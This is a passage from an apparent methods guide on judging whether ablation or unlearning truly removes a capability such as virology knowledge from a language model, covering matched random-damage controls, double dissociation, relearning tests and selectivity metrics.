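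If the team had listed immunology as a control, the intervention has failed, and renaming the target "virology and immunology" doesn't make it a success. Xu and colleagues similarly rule out turning a failed removal claim into a pass by excluding the component that failed. The team can treat the wider target as a new hypothesis, but then it needs fresh questions and new controls from subjects just outside that target, such as cell biology.

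### Does a removal claim need the second intervention?

Safety requires that an intervention remove virology from the model and leave Roman history intact. A second intervention that removes history instead tests neither requirement, and the developer has no use for the model it produces. The comparison with matched random damage already answers Teuber's worry that virology is more fragile than history.

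A removal can be perfectly selective even when a double dissociation is impossible. For example, writing malware requires the ability to read code. An intervention might remove malware writing and leave code reading intact, but no intervention can remove code reading and leave malware writing intact. Requiring a double dissociation would therefore rule out the kind of removal that developers want.

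A history score of 76 means little unless the score would have fallen if the model had lost its knowledge of history. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* gives an extreme case. GPT-2-small gets 0% on the study's arithmetic control, so every ablation appears to spare arithmetic when measured by accuracy. The log-probability of the right answer averages −7.44 and can still fall, so it is the better measure there. Less obvious failures are more worrying. The wrong options in a history exam might be so silly that a model can reject them without knowing any history. The scores of 80 and 76 would then look the same whether or not the model had lost its knowledge of history.

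The exam measures knowledge of history only if losing that knowledge lowers the score, and the 38 in the table is evidence that it does. The developer can't show this with the 16-point drop in the history score after random damage, because the damage may have made the model worse at reading questions, which would lower its score even on an exam with silly answer options.

That evidence is weak if the team chose the second intervention for its effect on test B, because the intervention may only lower that particular score. The team should choose it using other history material, then look at the kinds of mistakes the model makes. Han and colleagues did this for two of their domains. Models without their language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned well, while models without their physical-reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Such errors are better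 evidence of two different losses than a pair of low scores is.

The dispute comes from asking one intervention to do two things.

 

Calibrating the control test only requires a model that scores lower on history because it lacks knowledge of history, whether that knowledge was removed or never learned. The target score can fall too, so the calibration works even for code reading and malware. Showing that virology survives the loss of history is necessary to claim that the two capabilities are separable, but not to claim that virology was removed.

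A removal claim needs evidence that its control tests can detect a specific loss, and a second intervention is usually the easiest way to provide it. With a method like ToolDelete, the team only has to run it again on a fresh copy of the model with a different list of tools. A team trying the whole design for the first time could start with two capabilities that are likely to be separable, such as language and arithmetic. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found largely separate circuits for these two in five models.

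### Backups, relearning and a final run

Next, the team looks for backups in the copy without virology and disables those too. If the score falls from 35 to 27, backups had been supplying most of the remaining virology ability. The team then has to repeat all the control tests, because it has disabled more of the model.

Xu and colleagues recommend starting both the relearning test and the quantization test from the same saved model, so that one doesn't affect the other. If brief retraining restores far more virology knowledge than it teaches a model that never learned virology, the crossover is still valid, but it is evidence of selective suppression rather than removal.

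For the final run, the team freezes the method, the dose, the prompts and the pass marks, and uses questions that played no part in any earlier choice. It repeats unlearning with new seeds. An ablation may have no seed, since disabling the same heads always gives the same result. In that case, the team should repeat the search for components with a new sample of data. It can also disable the components in a different way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main experiments with components set to their average activity instead of zero, because zero is an arbitrary value that may carry information the model uses.

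### What a single score hides

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure selectivity, many of which produce a single number. An early method, amnesic probing, kept its controls separate. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from the internal activity of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a classifier to detect this information, deleted the directions in the activity that it relied on, and repeated this until new classifiers did no better than always naming the most common category.

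One control deleted the same number of random directions. The other restored the missing information and retrained the final step, to test whether losing that information was enough to explain the damage. Intact BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

| Information removed | After removal | After random removal | After giving it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
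| Grammatical relation (41 categories) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |

The control results are clear for part of speech. (The last figure exceeds 94.1% because the extra information and retraining help even an intact model.) The results are less clear for grammatical relations, because the method deleted 738 directions from a 768-dimensional representation, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage.

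A matched control is informative only if the intervention is precise enough to leave some performance to compare. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the amnesic probing experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of three properties. They then tried a method that deletes one direction per category. Removing 41 directions for grammatical relations lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%.

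A team could adapt the giving-back control by putting the missing virology facts in the prompt. If the altered model then does as well as the intact model given the same prompt, the loss of those facts explains its low score. If it does worse, the intervention has probably also harmed its reading or reasoning.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, defined two scores between 0 and 1. Both use separate classifiers that read the model's internal activity after an intervention. Completeness is 1 if the intervention fully changes the target property as intended, and selectivity is 1 if the readings of other properties stay the same. For removing a property with two values, such as singular and plural,

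completeness = 1 − 2d,

where d is the distance between the classifier's probability and 0.5. If the classifier still gives "singular" a probability of 0.7, completeness is 0.6. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into

reliability = 2CS / (C + S),

where C is completeness and S is selectivity. An intervention that does nothing has a perfect selectivity of 1 but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. That is sensible, but a thorough and destructive intervention (C = 0.9, S = 0.4) gets the same reliability, 0.55, as a gentle and incomplete one (C = 0.4, S = 0.9). A developer worried about virology would not consider them equal. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three scores to a newer model with 8 billion weights. All of them describe what classifiers can read inside a model, which may differ from what the model can do.

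*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) measures how much harder it becomes to tell the forgotten class from the others in each layer of an image classifier, then subtracts the loss of accuracy on the retained classes. The same subtraction with exam scores shows what a difference can hide. All three of these invented models started at 80 on both tests.

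| | Target | Control | Target drop minus control drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial removal, no side effect | 39 | 80 | 41 |
| The worked example | 35 | 76 | 41 |
| Full removal, broad damage | 25 | 66 | 41 |

In the last row the target is at chance, but the control has lost nearly as much as it would from matched random damage. The three scores also leave out immunology. Subtracting the worst side effect, as Quirke does, would reduce the score in the worked example from 41 to 17.

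A retain-only reference, which is a model trained without the forget set, changes what counts as success. Khan and colleagues measure how far an unlearned model is from such a reference:

D = |F − F*| + |R − R*|.

F and R are the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget and retain sets, and F* and R* are the reference's. D penalises forgetting too much as well as too little, but different failures can give the same D. For example, if the reference scores 80% on the forget set and 95% on the retain set, D is 0.10 for a model that scores 90% and 95% and has forgotten too little, for one that scores 70% and 95% and has forgotten too much, and for one that scores 80% and 85% and has lost knowledge it should have kept.

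A model can also match the reference's scores without matching its internal activity. Of the 170 models that still performed well on the retain set, 132 were closer to the reference than the original model was, as measured by D, but 159 were farther from it in their internal activity.

The choice of measures in a combined score can change which method ranks first. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison in which leaving out privacy reversed a ranking in favour of GradDiff. A team should therefore publish the full table of scores and set a separate pass mark for each.

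### Which claims the evidence permits

Each row of this table adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The target score falls | The model does worse on this test |
| A comparable control score falls significantly less | The intervention affects the target test more than the control test |
| The result crosses over with matched damage at several doses | General damage of the kinds tested doesn't explain the difference |
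| The result holds for several formats, calibrated controls from near to far, and fresh questions and seeds | The method selectively impairs the capability, relative to the controls named |
| The capability doesn't return through backups, or through relearning any faster than in a never-taught model | The method selectively removes the capability, as far as these tests can detect |

The worked example reaches the third row if the crossover holds at other doses. The immunology result keeps it from reaching the fourth, unless the team said from the start that it was willing to lose immunology.

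A double dissociation has no row in the table because it supports a different kind of claim, that each capability can be impaired without the other. Two interventions that only suppress answers can produce a double dissociation, so it doesn't show that either capability was removed. Claims about where a model stores a capability also need other evidence, because the heads Quirke studied were necessary for tasks whose computations they did not seem to carry out.

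### Cost, and capabilities that won't separate

Four doses, five seeds and three kinds of damage (to the target, to a control and at random) already require 60 altered copies of the model. Ablation can produce these with little computation because the copies need no training. Unlearning takes more computation, but Khan and colleagues trained all their models, most of them with about 7 billion weights, on a single consumer graphics card. They did this by training small add-ons with about 0.1% as many weights as the model.

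The never-taught model is the main expense, unless the knowledge came from a short final round of training, as in Khan and colleagues' audit. A team that can't afford one can still reach the fourth row of the table, but should then write "impairs" instead of "removes". It can also save money by running the cheap checks first. If ten matched random lesions impair virology performance as much as the intervention did, the team has no reason to pay for the rest.

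An intervention should fail the test if the two capabilities can't be separated, even though some may object that the test then asks for something impossible. The dose ladder can help to show why it failed. Suppose increasing doses lower virology scores to 65, 50 and 35, and immunology scores to 71, 61 and 52. At every dose, immunology loses about 60% as much as virology does, so a gentler version of the same intervention won't make the removal selective.

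This doesn't prove that the two subjects are inseparable, since another method might do better. Wybitul and colleagues found that the same unlearning methods did less collateral damage in models whose training had kept biology apart from other knowledge. But if several methods give the same result, the developer has to lose some immunology, keep some virology, or leave the knowledge in place and restrict who can use it, which requires no claim of removal.
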